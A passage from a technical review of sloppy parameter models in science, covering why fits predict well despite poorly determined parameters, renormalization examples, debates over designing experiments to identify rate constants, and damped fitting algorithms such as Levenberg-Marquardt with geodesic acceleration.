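Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative and ξ is some time in the interval spanned by t and the reading times. Let R be the typical time over which the model's behaviour changes, so that f⁽ⁿ⁾/n! is no larger than about 1/Rⁿ. A new reading at time s then multiplies the possible error at t by about |t − s|/R, so each reading reduces the error as long as it is less than R away from t.

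For example, if R = 1, a reading at −0.5 leaves a possible error of 0.75 in the predicted value at t = 0.25. Adding a reading at 0 reduces this error to 0.19, and adding another at 0.5 reduces it to 0.05.

Transtrum and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of infinitely many decaying exponentials with nonnegative amplitudes. They fix the sum at 1 when t = 0 and at 1/e, or 0.37, when t = 1. The value at t = 1/4 can then lie anywhere from 0.37 to 0.78. If they also fix the value at t = 1/2 to the middle of its possible range, the value at t = 1/4 must lie between 0.56 and 0.65. The additional fixed value narrows the range at t = 1/4 by about three quarters, even though the model has infinitely many parameters.

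This helps explain why a fit can predict well without determining the parameters. The stiff parameter combinations set the main features of the curve, and the sloppy ones only adjust it between measurements, where it can't vary much.

The argument is much weaker outside the range of the data. In the example with R = 1, the possible error at t = 2 grows from 2.5 after the first reading to 5 after the second and 7.5 after the third. The argument also doesn't directly explain the successful prediction about the PI3K inhibitor in the previous section, because that prediction concerned a new experimental condition, not a time between two readings.

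Interpolation also explains why model manifolds are surprisingly flat. When a few readings almost completely determine the rest of the curve, the remaining predictions are close to weighted sums of those readings. Weighted sums describe a flat surface, so the manifold stays close to one. Statisticians noticed this flatness in the early 1980s but couldn't explain it.

### Parameters that can stand in for one another

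An earlier derivation works with the parameters instead of the measurement times. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* (2006), Waterfall, Casey and colleagues considered least-squares models whose predictions stay the same when any two parameters swap values. They also assumed that all the parameters lie within a small distance ε of a common value. A mixture of equal amounts of radioactive substances with similar decay rates fits this description.

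The predictions of such a model depend on the parameters only through symmetric sums of their deviations from the common value, of the squared deviations, of the cubed deviations and so on. Changing one parameter changes the first sum by the same amount, the second in proportion to the parameter's deviation and the third in proportion to the deviation squared. These powers form another Vandermonde matrix, this one built from the parameters. Because the Fisher information matrix contains the Jacobian twice, the mth largest eigenvalue scales as ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. With ε = 0.1, each eigenvalue is about 100 times smaller than the one before.

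For a mixture of decaying substances, Waterfall and colleagues derive a formula for the matrix when the readings are spread evenly over the logarithm of time and the parameters are the logarithms of the decay rates. Each entry is proportional to γᵢγⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)², where γᵢ and γⱼ are two of the rates. With three substances whose rates are 1, 1.2 and 1.44, the eigenvalues are in the ratio 1 to 0.011 to 0.00005.

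They also applied the formula to twelve commercially available radioactive isotopes with half-lives below 100 days. Neighbouring eigenvalues differ by nearly a factor of ten, and the largest is ten billion times the smallest. The calculation uses the correct model, the true decay rates and a complete set of data, so neither a faulty model nor missing data causes this spread.

The scaling rule relied on a statement about matrices that Waterfall and colleagues had tested numerically but not proved. *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* later proved it. If S is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, then multiplying its rows and columns by 1, ε, ε² and so on gives a matrix whose (m+1)th largest eigenvalue is at most a constant times ε²ᵐ.

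The proof subtracts a matrix that has at most m nonzero eigenvalues and exactly matches the original in its first m rows and columns. Every entry of the remainder has a factor of ε²ᵐ or a higher power of ε. The subtracted matrix contributes at most m large eigenvalues, so the original matrix's (m+1)th largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the size of the remainder.

Real models rarely have interchangeable parameters. For example, the 48 rate constants in the PC12 model describe different reactions. Waterfall and colleagues suggest that such models contain hidden groups of parameters with similar effects. When they let both the decay rates and the initial amounts of the radioactive substances vary, they obtained two groups. The gaps between eigenvalues are very regular within each group, but the combined spectrum has irregular gaps like those in the PC12 spectrum. This makes hidden groups plausible,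 but it doesn't show that the PC12 model contains them.

### A limit for whole classes of models

A Taylor series about the centre of an interval becomes less accurate towards the ends. The 2018 Chebyshev paper obtains tighter limits with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error more evenly. It rescales time t to run from −1 to 1 and assumes each predicted curve extends smoothly to complex values of t inside an ellipse around the interval. The number ρ > 1 gives the size of the ellipse, and M is the largest value the prediction can reach inside it.

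If the experimenter takes N readings, an ellipsoid encloses the whole model manifold. For j from 2 to N, its jth width satisfies

width ≤ 2M√(4N² − 3N) ρ²⁻ʲ / √(ρ² − 1) + 4Mρ¹⁻ᴺ / (ρ − 1)

The first term falls by a factor of ρ with each successive width. The second is the error from truncating the series, which becomes small as N grows. Smoother models have a larger ρ, so their ribbons are thinner.

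The paper compares this prediction with three models that have little in common:

- A sum of eleven exponentials with adjustable amplitudes and decay rates.
- The speed of an enzyme reaction at different concentrations, which depends on four parameters.
- The number of infected people in an epidemic, which depends on the infection and recovery rates, the population size and the initial numbers of infected and recovered people.

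Each model makes predictions at eleven evenly spaced points. All three manifolds fit inside the same ellipsoid, and their widths shrink at close to the predicted rate, with ρ about 3.81, which reduces the width by a factor of about 170,000 over nine steps.

For these models, the limit is close to the actual widths. But the paper considers only parameter values that satisfy its smoothness condition, so the comparison can't show how many scientific models satisfy it. Transtrum and colleagues expect chaotic models to be exceptions, because a tiny change in their parameters can completely change their later behaviour. The main theorem also excludes curves with kinks or jumps, although the paper obtains a slower decline for curves with limited smoothness.

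The limit also weakens when an experimenter varies more than one condition, such as time and temperature. A polynomial in two variables has one constant term, two first-order terms, three second-order terms and so on, and the limits on the widths come in groups of the same sizes. With ρ = 3.81, the limits fall by a factor of about 55 over the first ten widths, compared with 170,000 for a single variable. Limited flexibility also does not explain sloppiness in deep neural networks, which can fit even random labels, as Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*.

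### From widths to eigenvalues

These smoothness bounds limit the manifold's widths, but the surveys mostly report Fisher eigenvalues, which also depend on the choice of parameters. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain these spectra. The parameters that scientists choose must also reflect the manifold's shape.

The manifold's widths are often roughly proportional to the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues, plausibly because a rate constant usually has a limited effect. Transtrum and colleagues found that changing a combination of rates by about a factor of ten covers most of the available range of behaviour. Such a change is a step of roughly fixed length in the logarithms of the rates. If a step of that length crosses the manifold in every direction, the width in each direction is roughly the step length times the square root of the corresponding Fisher eigenvalue.

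In their longer paper, Transtrum and colleagues give an argument by Yoav Kallus that shows this for one limiting case. The model is a sum of exponentials with so many closely spaced decay rates that it can fit the data by changing only the amplitudes. The amplitudes are positive and add up to at most 1, so the allowed values form a higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron, whose widths vary relatively little. Because the predictions are linear in the amplitudes, a single matrix maps this shape onto the manifold, stretching it the same way everywhere. The manifold's widths must therefore closely follow the matrix's singular values.

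No such proof covers nonlinear models in general. The evidence for them is numerical and includes the PC12 model, whose measured widths were far smaller than expected from its eigenvalues. Transtrum and colleagues also measured widths by slicing the manifold with a flat surface instead of following geodesics, and got comparable results.

### Redundancy, time scales and chance

Exact redundancy is a simpler explanation for small eigenvalues, but it produces zeros, not a steady decline over many orders of magnitude.

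Widely separated time scales are a more serious alternative explanation, and they can add to sloppiness, but they aren't necessary for it. A model that combines reactions lasting milliseconds with others lasting hours can have a large range of eigenvalues, but Quinn and colleagues point out that this separation doesn't explain why the eigenvalues are spread so evenly. The PC12 model also stayed sloppy even with every rate constant set to one.

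In the radioactive mixture, separating the time scales can even remove sloppiness. Waterfall and colleagues' formula gives an eigenvalue ratio of about 240 for decay rates of 1 and 1.2, but only 1.1 for rates of 1 and 100. The formula assumes readings over all time scales, which make the fast and slow decays easy to tell apart. If the experimenter recorded only the slow decay, the fast rate would have almost no effect on the data and its eigenvalue would be tiny.

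Chance correlations are too weak to explain the observed spectra. Waterfall and colleagues fitted a plane with 48 adjustable slopes to 68 random data points, matching the numbers of rate constants and data points in the PC12 model. For large random matrices of the same proportions, standard theory gives a ratio of about 130 between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In 16 of the 17 systems biology models, that ratio exceeded a million.

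### How diffusion hides its details

The smoothness theorems apply to models that predict numbers with Gaussian errors, but some sloppy models predict probabilities for whole arrangements of particles or magnets. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) studied two cases where physicists already knew which details matter on large scales.

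The first model describes particles hopping along a line of sites. At each time step, a particle can stay where it is or move up to three sites in either direction, and seven parameters give the rates of the seven possible moves. All the particles start at one site. After t steps, an observer counts the particles at every site, with the same measurement error at each.

After one step, the number of particles at each site depends on only one parameter. The Fisher matrix is the identity, so all seven eigenvalues equal 1 and the model isn't sloppy. After many steps, a particle can reach the same site by many sequences of moves, whose effects become hard to distinguish.

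When there is no average drift, the eigenvalues at late times are approximately proportional to

t² × (Dt/9)^(−n − ½), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here D is the variance of a single hop, and 9 is the square of the longest possible hop. Each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a factor of about Dt/9, apart from numerical constants. Because this factor doesn't depend on n, the eigenvalues are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If all seven moves are equally likely, D is 4 and the factor is about 44 after 100 steps.

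| What the parameter combination controls | How the eigenvalue changes with time | Effect of waiting four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^1.5 | 8 times larger |
| Average drift | t^0.5 | 2 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | t^−0.5 | 2 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness of the distribution | t^−1.5 | 8 times smaller |
| Weight of its tails | t^−2.5 | 32 times smaller |

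The first three combinations correspond to the three terms of the diffusion equation, which describes particles spreading through a fluid. Machta and colleagues' calculation explains why the equation needs no further terms. Symmetry can remove drift, and conservation of particles can fix the total number, but random motion always causes some spreading. At late times, this spreading is easier to detect than lopsidedness or any finer detail.

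The same change appears in the shape of the model manifold. In their 2015 review, Transtrum and colleagues plot the predictions of many randomly chosen hopping rules that conserve the number of particles. After one step, the predictions form what they call a "hyper-blob", with no especially thin direction, and two rules with the same drift and rate of spreading can give very different predictions. After several steps, the blob has collapsed towards a two-dimensional surface, and those two rules give almost the same predictions.

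As the particles spread, their distribution becomes a broad, smooth curve that changes little over the length of one hop. Machta and colleagues expand the Fisher matrix in powers of a small ratio, the squared difference between two hop lengths, divided by Dt. Each extra power contributes a smaller eigenvalue. This is closely related mathematically to the smoothness argument, in which each extra Taylor term contributes a smaller width.

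### Which details survive in a magnet

The second model is a version of the Ising model of magnetism. It has a 64 by 64 grid of spins, tiny magnets that can each point up or down. One of its 13 parameters is an external magnetic field, and the other 12 are couplings between each spin and its near neighbours. The model predicts a probability for every possible arrangement of the spins.

The magnetic field multiplies the sum of all the spins on the grid, and each coupling multiplies the sum of the products of spin pairs at a given separation. The entries of the Fisher matrix are the covariances of these sums, so a parameter is easy to infer when its sum fluctuates strongly. Machta and colleagues estimated the covariances from between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated arrangements.

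Two eigenvalues are very large at the critical point, the temperature at which the material is on the verge of becoming magnetic and patches of aligned spins appear at every size. One corresponds to the magnetic field, and the other to a combination of couplings that acts like a change in temperature. The remaining eigenvalues cluster around a common value, so the model is not sloppy when an observer can see every spin.

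Machta and colleagues then hid half the spins, as if keeping only the black squares of a chessboard, and repeated the process with the spins that remained. At each step, they asked how well the visible spins could determine the original parameters. Discarding data cannot increase any eigenvalue. The two large ones hardly changed, while the others steadily shrank and spread apart.

This is what we would expect from the renormalization group, a method for describing a system on larger and larger scales while tracking how its parameters change. If each step increases the length scale by a factor b, a small parameter change is multiplied by bʸ. Physicists call the direction of the change relevant if y is positive, marginal if it is zero and irrelevant if it is negative.

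For marginal and irrelevant directions in this two-dimensional model, each step multiplies the Fisher eigenvalue by b²ʸ⁻². Hiding half the spins corresponds to b = √2, which gives these results:

| Exponent y | Eigenvalue after one step | Eigenvalue after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| −2 | 1/8 | 1/4,096 |
| −4 | 1/32 | About one millionth |

Machta and colleagues found that their simulations agreed with these exponents, which match an independent theoretical prediction. (The later review by Quinn and colleagues labels the same results with exponents of 0, −1 and −2.)

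The field and temperature directions are relevant, with exponents of 15/8 and 1. They affect the overall magnetisation and the size of the patches of aligned spins, so an observer can measure their effects without seeing every spin. Their eigenvalues stay almost constant until the distance between visible spins approaches the size of the largest patches.

### From physics to other sciences

Machta and colleagues conclude that the same hierarchy of parameters explains both simple physical theories and predictive models in other sciences. Their calculations show this clearly for the two physical models, where sloppiness grows with the ratio of the observation scale to the scale of a single hop or spin. For other sciences, they rely mainly on the similar eigenvalue spectra, and they acknowledge that many of those models lack a clear separation between microscopic and macroscopic scales.

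The microscopic scale is harder to identify in a biochemical network. The 17 systems biology models remained sloppy even with a perfect record of every molecule, so hidden molecules cannot be the cause. Smoothness explains their sloppiness more directly, because the concentrations they predict usually change gradually with time. Quinn and colleagues are also more cautious about the connection, writing only that sloppiness in the two kinds of system "may be qualitatively similar".

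## Can better experiments determine the sloppy parameters?

A model is sloppy for a particular set of measurements, so a different set might determine the parameters that the usual data constrain only weakly. Gutenkunst and colleagues assumed a perfect recording of every molecule in their 17 models, but only under conditions from the original publications. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* (2010), Apgar, Witmer and colleagues asked what would happen if experimenters could also change the cells. They simulated every experiment with the PC12 model of growth-factor signalling.

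### Why a second experiment can help so much

The Fisher information matrices of independent experiments add. Repeating an experiment therefore doubles every eigenvalue, which shortens every error bar by a factor of 1.4 but leaves the ratios between eigenvalues unchanged. A different experiment can shorten the error bars much more if its sloppy direction differs from that of the first.

In the two-exponential model, suppose the experimenter takes the same three readings from a second sample with half as much of the second substance. The decay rate b must then change about twice as much to cancel a given change in a, so the sloppy direction turns.

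| Experiments | Smaller eigenvalue | Error bar along the sloppy direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 13.7 | 0.27 |
| Second sample | 4.9 | 0.45 |
| Original sample, measured twice | 27 | 0.19 |
| Both samples | 199 | 0.07 |

The second sample is worse than the first on its own, but the pair is far better than two runs of the original. Apgar and colleagues call such experiments complementary.

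### Five experiments for 48 rate constants

Their simulated experimenter could choose among five doses of each growth factor, including none, and could raise or lower the levels of up to three proteins a hundredfold. This gave 164,500 candidate experiments. Each measured every molecule in the model at the equivalent of 100 time points, with a 10% error in each reading.

There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose five experiments from this list, too many to check. Apgar and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. They computed one matrix for each candidate and began with the experiment that determined the most parameter combinations. They then added each candidate's matrix to the running total, kept the one that gave the best result, and repeated. A combination counted as determined if the upper end of its 95% confidence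 interval was no more than 10% above the lower end.

The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 combinations. Five experiments together determined all 48 combinations and all 48 individual rate constants. A greedy search can miss better sets of experiments, so four might have been enough.

The combination of experiments mattered more than how informative each one was by itself. When Apgar and colleagues combined the experiments that performed best individually, even 20 of them failed to determine every rate constant. Twenty random experiments also failed, and beyond the first few experiments, choosing at random worked about as well as choosing the best individual performers.

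The search also depended on how drastically the experimenter could alter the cell:

| Allowed changes | Rate constants determined | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-factor doses only | 25 of 48 | 2 |
| Doses and one protein level | 45 of 48 | 17 |
| Doses and up to two protein levels | 47 of 48 | 8 |
| Doses and up to three protein levels | 48 of 48 | 5 |

Much of the benefit comes from the way enzymes work. In the model, 44 of the 48 constants belong to 22 enzyme reactions whose speed is

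speed = k × E × S / (K + S)

Here E is the amount of enzyme, S is the amount of the molecule it acts on, k is the enzyme's top speed, and K is the value of S at which it reaches half that speed. When S is much smaller than K, the speed depends almost entirely on the ratio k/K. For example, with k = 10, K = 100 and S = 1, doubling both constants raises the speed by only 0.5%. If the cell makes a hundred times as much of the molecule, doubling both constants raises the speed by 33%. Some of the selected experiments made S large enough relative to K for the two constants to have separate effects.

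The result also requires that the model have no exact redundancy. Chis and colleagues later checked this for the PC12 model in their 2014 paper and found that perfect recordings of all its molecules would determine every constant at least locally, meaning that no other nearby values would give the same data.

### How much came from the extra data

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, replied that part of the improvement came from having many more effective data points. In lecture slides, Transtrum (2017) puts the increase at about 200-fold. The original fit used 68 data points, covered only a few of the molecules and assumed errors of 20%. After the five new experiments, the eigenvalues still span five orders of magnitude, so the model remains sloppy.

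A rough calculation suggests that the comment explains much of the gain, but not all of it. In the quadratic approximation, each rate constant's confidence interval spanned at least a factor of 1,000 with the original data. Repeating the same experiments 200 times would shrink the error bars on the logarithms of the rate constants by a factor of √200, or about 14, reducing the span to a factor of about 1.6. Halving the measurement error as well would reduce it to 1.3, still above the target of 1.1. The 20 random experiments are stronger evidence that the choice of experiments matters, because they supplied four times as many readings as the five selected ones and still failed.

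In *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) maintained their main conclusion that the parameters are "in principle knowable". They attributed the large uncertainties to the choice of experiments, not to an intrinsic property of biological networks. In *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) then tested the approach on the same pathway, using synthetic data for a handful of selected experiments.

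The two sides were partly answering different questions. Apgar and colleagues asked whether any feasible set of experiments could determine the constants, while the comment concerned how much data that would take. Apgar and colleagues acknowledged that current techniques usually measure only some of the molecules, and only at some time points.

### What widens the eigenvalue spectrum

Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and cure of sloppiness in ordinary differential equation models*, tried to reproduce sloppy spectra without any particular biological model. They filled the Jacobian with random numbers, then gradually gave it the structure of a real experiment. They called a model sloppy if its spectrum spanned at least six powers of ten and not sloppy if it spanned at most three.

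Their first addition was the correlation between neighbouring readings in a time course. With 30 parameters and 1,000 readings, longer time courses gave wider spectra:

| Arrangement of the 1,000 readings | Width in powers of ten |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.28 |
| 40 time courses of 25 readings | 1.22 |
| 8 time courses of 125 readings | 2.21 |
| One time course of 1,000 readings | 3.68 |

They reached a width of about six by making the time courses differ strongly from one another but vary little internally, which split the eigenvalues into two groups. They also set 95% of the entries to zero, to mimic how most measurements in a network respond to only a few of its parameters. This almost closed the gap between the groups, and the resulting spectrum closely resembled those of published models.

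To look for experiments that reduce sloppiness, Tönsing and colleagues used a simulated network of six genes with 29 parameters, taken from a public competition in parameter estimation. An experimenter could measure any of 12 molecules at any of ten times, after any of 442 combinations of genetic changes, giving 53,040 possible readings. A typical set of 1,160 readings from an intermediate stage of the competition gave a width of 5.94. The best design they found used only 54 readings and had a width of 1.74, so its largest eigenvalue was about 55 times its smallest.

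This design came from a D-optimal search, which maximises the product of the eigenvalues and so minimises the volume of the confidence region. In good designs, each reading responded to several parameters, so the experimenter did not have to measure them one by one.

This cure would be hard to carry out in a laboratory. It can combine isolated readings from many different genetic changes, and Tönsing and colleagues rescaled the readings to carry the same total amount of information. To match this, an experimenter would have to repeat the weakest measurements until their noise was low enough. The calculation also used the true parameter values, which an experimenter wouldn't know.

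Tönsing and colleagues show convincingly that the eigenvalue spread depends on both the model and the experiment. They also suggest that the similar spectra in biology, diffusion and magnetism are a coincidence, but their evidence for this is weak. They attribute the spread partly to correlations between neighbouring readings, which are expected from the smoothness argument in the previous section. Avoiding these correlations narrows the spectrum, but that does not show that the correlations are accidental.

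### Sloppy but identifiable, and the reverse

Chis, Villaverde and colleagues (2016), in *On the relationship between sloppiness and identifiability*, designed experiments for the same six-gene network under a fixed budget of 20 units, but no design removed the sloppiness. Deleting a gene and measuring all the messenger RNAs, for example, each cost two units.

They compared three goals: shrinking the confidence region, shortening its longest axis, and reducing the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

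| Design goal | Eigenvalue ratio | Average relative confidence interval | Widest relative confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest volume | 3.1 million | 23% | 76% |
| Shortest longest axis | 1.2 million | 17% | 58% |
| Smallest eigenvalue ratio | 50,000 | 23% | 81% |

The design with the smallest ratio was the least sloppy but had the widest interval for its worst parameter. The ratio can fall because the well-determined parameter combinations become less certain, which does not improve estimates of the others. Chis and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to reduce the parameter uncertainties directly.

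Their example of a sloppy model with identifiable parameters is a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. With 56 readings, the eigenvalue ratio was around ten billion. Two further designed experiments reduced it to about 5,000. The confidence intervals then averaged 4.7%, and the worst was 10.5%. Chis and colleagues count any ratio above 1,000 as sloppy, but Tönsing and colleagues would place this ratio between sloppy and not sloppy.

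In a clearer example from Dufresne and colleagues, a model with parameters a and b predicts the two numbers 10ᴺa and b. If both measurements have a noise of 1, the eigenvalue ratio is 10²ᴺ. With N = 6, the ratio is a trillion, but the data still determine a to within a millionth and b to within 1. The sloppiness is not a problem if that precision is good enough for b.

Conversely, an experiment can fail to determine the parameters of a model that isn't sloppy, even one as simple as a chain of two reactions. In an example from Chis and colleagues, one substance turns into a second at rate 2, and the second decays at rate 4. The experimenter starts with 0.5 units of the first substance and measures both substances once, at time 1. The larger eigenvalue is only about four times the smaller, so the model isn't sloppy, but both eigenvalues are too small for the data to determine the rates. Starting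 with more of the first substance increases every prediction in proportion. If the noise stays the same, the error bars on both rates shrink, but the ratio of the eigenvalues doesn't change.

Choosing when to measure can help more than taking more measurements. In a model of yeast producing ethanol, only the last few ethanol readings carried information about two of the parameters. Thirty readings at well-chosen times determined these parameters better than 60 evenly spaced ones.

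Chis and colleagues conclude that sloppiness is of little use for identifying biological models. This is fair if the aim is to estimate parameters, since confidence intervals directly measure the uncertainty in each one. But sloppiness still helps explain why a model can predict well even when those intervals are wide.

### When the noise is not small

The design methods above rely on the Fisher matrix, whose quadratic approximation can fail at realistic noise levels. Dufresne and colleagues construct a model that isn't sloppy at all according to its Fisher matrix, but whose parameters can still be practically unidentifiable. Its two parameters, with a at least ½ and b unrestricted, give the predictions

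a / (a² + b²) and −b / (a² + b²)

The two Fisher eigenvalues are equal at every interior point of parameter space. But as the parameters grow, both predictions approach zero, so very different large parameter values become almost impossible to tell apart.

Suppose the true parameters are a = 5 and b = 0, which give the predictions 0.2 and 0, and the noise is 0.1. The Fisher matrix gives an error bar of 2.5 in every direction, so the parameters acceptable at two standard deviations should lie within 5 of the true point. The actual acceptable region contains every point with a greater than 2.5, so a has no upper limit and b has no limit.

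Dufresne and colleagues propose measuring sloppiness by comparing Kullback-Leibler divergences at a chosen distance δ from the true parameters θ₀:

S(δ) = (largest divergence at distance δ) / (smallest divergence at distance δ)

If the modeller uses Euclidean distance, S(δ) becomes the ordinary ratio of Fisher eigenvalues as δ approaches zero. In the example, S(δ) is 1 for tiny changes but 81 at a distance of 4, because moving from a = 5 to a = 1 changes the predictions nine times as much as moving from a = 5 to a = 9.

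This definition avoids the small-noise approximation, but it still depends on the choice of reference distance. It also requires finding the most and least disruptive changes at each distance, which takes more work than computing one matrix. Raman, Anderson and Papachristodoulou developed a method that makes this feasible for large systems of differential equations.

Apgar and colleagues point out that the quadratic approximation becomes more accurate as experiments narrow the parameter range. The difficulty is greatest for the first experiments, which an experimenter has to choose with only a rough idea of the parameters. In the enzyme example, whether a hundredfold increase in S separates k from K depends on the value of K. Apgar and colleagues built another version of the PC12 model with more typical values of K, and it fitted the original data equally well. In this version, changing only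 one protein level at a time was enough to determine all 48 constants, although it took 15 experiments.

### When the model leaves something out

These simulations settle part of the dispute by showing that, if the equations are correct, well-chosen and sufficiently precise experiments can determine parameters that ordinary data constrain poorly. Apgar and colleagues state that their conclusions about prediction depend on the model's structure being accurate enough. Real biological models leave out many reactions, and modellers often don't know which omissions matter.

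*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) argues that this makes complementary experiments risky, because the mechanisms that matter vary from one experiment to another. A model can omit a reaction that has little effect under ordinary conditions, but that reaction may become important when an experiment changes protein levels a hundredfold. The model then has a large systematic error and can no longer fit the data well.

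The two-exponential model shows how such an error can also go unnoticed. Suppose that removing half of the second substance accidentally removes 5% of the first, and the model doesn't include this loss. Even if the readings happen to contain no random error, fitting both samples gives a = 1.14 and b = 1.05, with error bars of about 0.05. The true values are 1 and 1.2, so both estimates are off by nearly three error bars, and the fit reverses which substance decays faster. The fitted curves still look acceptable, because none of the six readings differs from them by much more than the expected noise.

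The faulty fit also makes some predictions worse. It predicts that the first substance alone would have an activity of 0.32 ± 0.015 at t = 1, when the true value is 0.37. Fitting only the original sample would give 0.37 ± 0.06, which is less precise but correct. If the accidental loss were much larger, no pair of rates would fit both samples, and the experimenter would see that something was wrong.

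Each addition of missing detail to the model brings new parameters, and many of them may be hard to determine from the available data. White and colleagues use the term "sloppy system" for a sequence of increasingly detailed models that become sloppy as they approach microscopic accuracy. They recommend comparing models with different levels of detail instead of trying to estimate every parameter in one of them.

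This is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate from a single model, but complementary experiments are still useful. A bad fit under new conditions can reveal a missing mechanism that wasn't apparent in the original data. The experimenter then needs to treat the misfit as evidence against the model rather than simply adjust the parameters to minimize it.

### Measuring only what a prediction needs

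A modeller often needs one prediction rather than the values of all the parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already recommended optimal experimental design for such cases in 2007, so the researchers who described sloppiness in biology never opposed designed experiments in general. Preston and colleagues' 2025 primer defines practical identifiability in terms of purpose, which is consistent with this approach.

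The target can completely change which experiment is worth doing. The next table gives the uncertainty of two predictions, assuming that the two-exponential model is correct and the second sample has no accidental loss.

| Data | Total activity of the original sample at t = 1.5 | First substance alone at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.0078 | 0.063 |
| Original sample, measured twice | 0.0055 | 0.044 |
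| Both samples | 0.0051 | 0.014 |

For predicting the total activity, the second sample is barely better than repeating the first experiment. But predicting the first substance alone requires knowing its decay rate, and the second sample reduces the uncertainty in that rate by more than a factor of four.

Apgar and colleagues suggest adapting their search in this way to determine only the parameter combinations that affect the intended predictions. They doubt that this would save much work, because five experiments were enough to determine every combination, and the resulting model would be less useful for other predictions. They assume that the model is correct and the data are rich. If the model is only approximate, a narrower target also lets the experimenter stay closer to the conditions in which the model has already worked. In the two-exponential example, someone who needs only the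 total activity can repeat the original measurement and avoid the accidental loss in the second sample.

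## Fitting and simplifying models with the model manifold

An algorithm searching for the best fit can run into an edge of the model manifold and stop there, far from the data. But each edge is also a model with one fewer parameter, so a modeller can use the edges to remove parameters that the predictions don't need.

### Why fits stall

Most fitting algorithms start from a guess and improve it step by step. The Gauss-Newton method assumes that the predictions change in a straight line with the parameters and jumps to the point that would then fit best:

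δ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr

Here r lists the differences between predictions and data in units of the noise, and J contains their derivatives, so JᵀJ is the Fisher information matrix. Its inverse divides the step's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so steps tend to be longest along sloppy directions and often reach far beyond the region where the straight-line assumption holds.

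Gauss-Newton can fail badly on the two-exponential model. Suppose the three readings exactly match the model's predictions for a = 1 and b = 1.2, the noise is 0.01, and the fit adjusts the logarithms of the rates, starting from a = 5 and b = 6. The first Gauss-Newton step divides a by about 10¹⁸ and multiplies b by about 10²². One substance then effectively never decays and the other vanishes almost immediately, so the model predicts an activity of 1 at all three times.

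This point is a corner of the manifold. The cost has fallen by about half, so an algorithm that accepts any improvement keeps the step. Small changes in either logarithm no longer affect the predictions, so the search stops even though a perfect fit exists.

Transtrum and colleagues call this drift to extreme values parameter evaporation. It can be correct, because the true best fit to noisy data often has some parameters at zero or infinity. It is a problem when parameters evaporate before the algorithm has found the region of good fits.

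A fit that avoids the edges can still be slow. Near the best fit, an algorithm must follow a long, narrow canyon, and it can only take small steps if each one must reduce the fitting error. Transtrum and Sethna (2012), in *Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization*, found that changes that speed up progress along the canyon usually make evaporation more likely.

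### Damping and geodesic acceleration

The Levenberg-Marquardt method, the most common algorithm for such fits, adds a damping term to the Gauss-Newton step:

δ = −(JᵀJ + μDᵀD)⁻¹Jᵀr

The diagonal matrix D sets a scale for each parameter, and μ sets the strength of the damping. In the simplest version, D is the identity, so damping adds μ to every eigenvalue. This greatly shortens steps along directions with eigenvalues well below μ but hardly affects steps along the stiffest directions. The algorithm raises μ after a failed step and lowers it after a successful one.

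At the starting guess in the example, the eigenvalues are about 657 and 0.6. Damping of 500 raises them to 1,157 and about 501. The first step then leads to a = 0.65 and b = 1.53, where all three predictions are within 0.1 of the readings.

Geometrically, damping is equivalent to plotting the predictions and the parameters together, so that the parameters become extra coordinates. An edge at infinite parameter values is then infinitely far away, so the algorithm can't reach it in a few steps.

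The choice of D raises the problem of units again. Marquardt's version scales each parameter's damping by the model's sensitivity to that parameter, making the method independent of units. But when a parameter starts to evaporate, the model becomes less sensitive to it, so its damping falls when damping is most important. Transtrum and Sethna recommend scaling by sensitivity with a minimum level of damping.

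Even a well-damped step is straight, while the canyon usually curves. Transtrum and Sethna therefore add a correction called geodesic acceleration:

δ₂ = −½(JᵀJ + μDᵀD)⁻¹Jᵀr″

Here r″ is the second derivative of r along the first step, δ₁. Estimating it takes one extra run of the model, whereas estimating J numerically takes about one run per parameter. The formula omits a term that depends on the curvature of the manifold. This term is usually small because most of the nonlinearity comes from how the parameters label points on the manifold. *Geodesic acceleration and the small-curvature approximation for nonlinear least squares* (2012) derives the same correction without differential geometry and concludes that it preserves the original method's convergence properties.

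If the correction is large compared with the first step, the approximation has broken down, so the algorithm rejects any step for which 2|δ₂|/|δ₁| exceeds a limit, typically 0.75. In the example, the ratio is in the hundreds for the disastrous Gauss-Newton step and about 1.7 for the step with damping of 500, so the algorithm would reject both and take a shorter step. Rejecting the damped step slows the fit somewhat, because that step would have worked.

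### What the benchmarks found

Transtrum and Sethna tested their changes on 17 fitting problems. Most came from two standard collections, and others came from research, including the 48-parameter PC12 model and an 81-parameter neural network that predicts concrete strength. They measured how often the algorithm found a minimum, how good the fit was, and how many times it computed J, which takes most of the time in large problems.

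With a few exceptions, geodesic acceleration improved all three measures. It typically reduced how often the algorithm computed J by a factor of two to ten, and by a factor of 70 in the best case. Allowing some uphill steps made certain fits 30 times faster, but often made the algorithm less likely to find a good fit. Updating an old J instead of recomputing it had a similar drawback.

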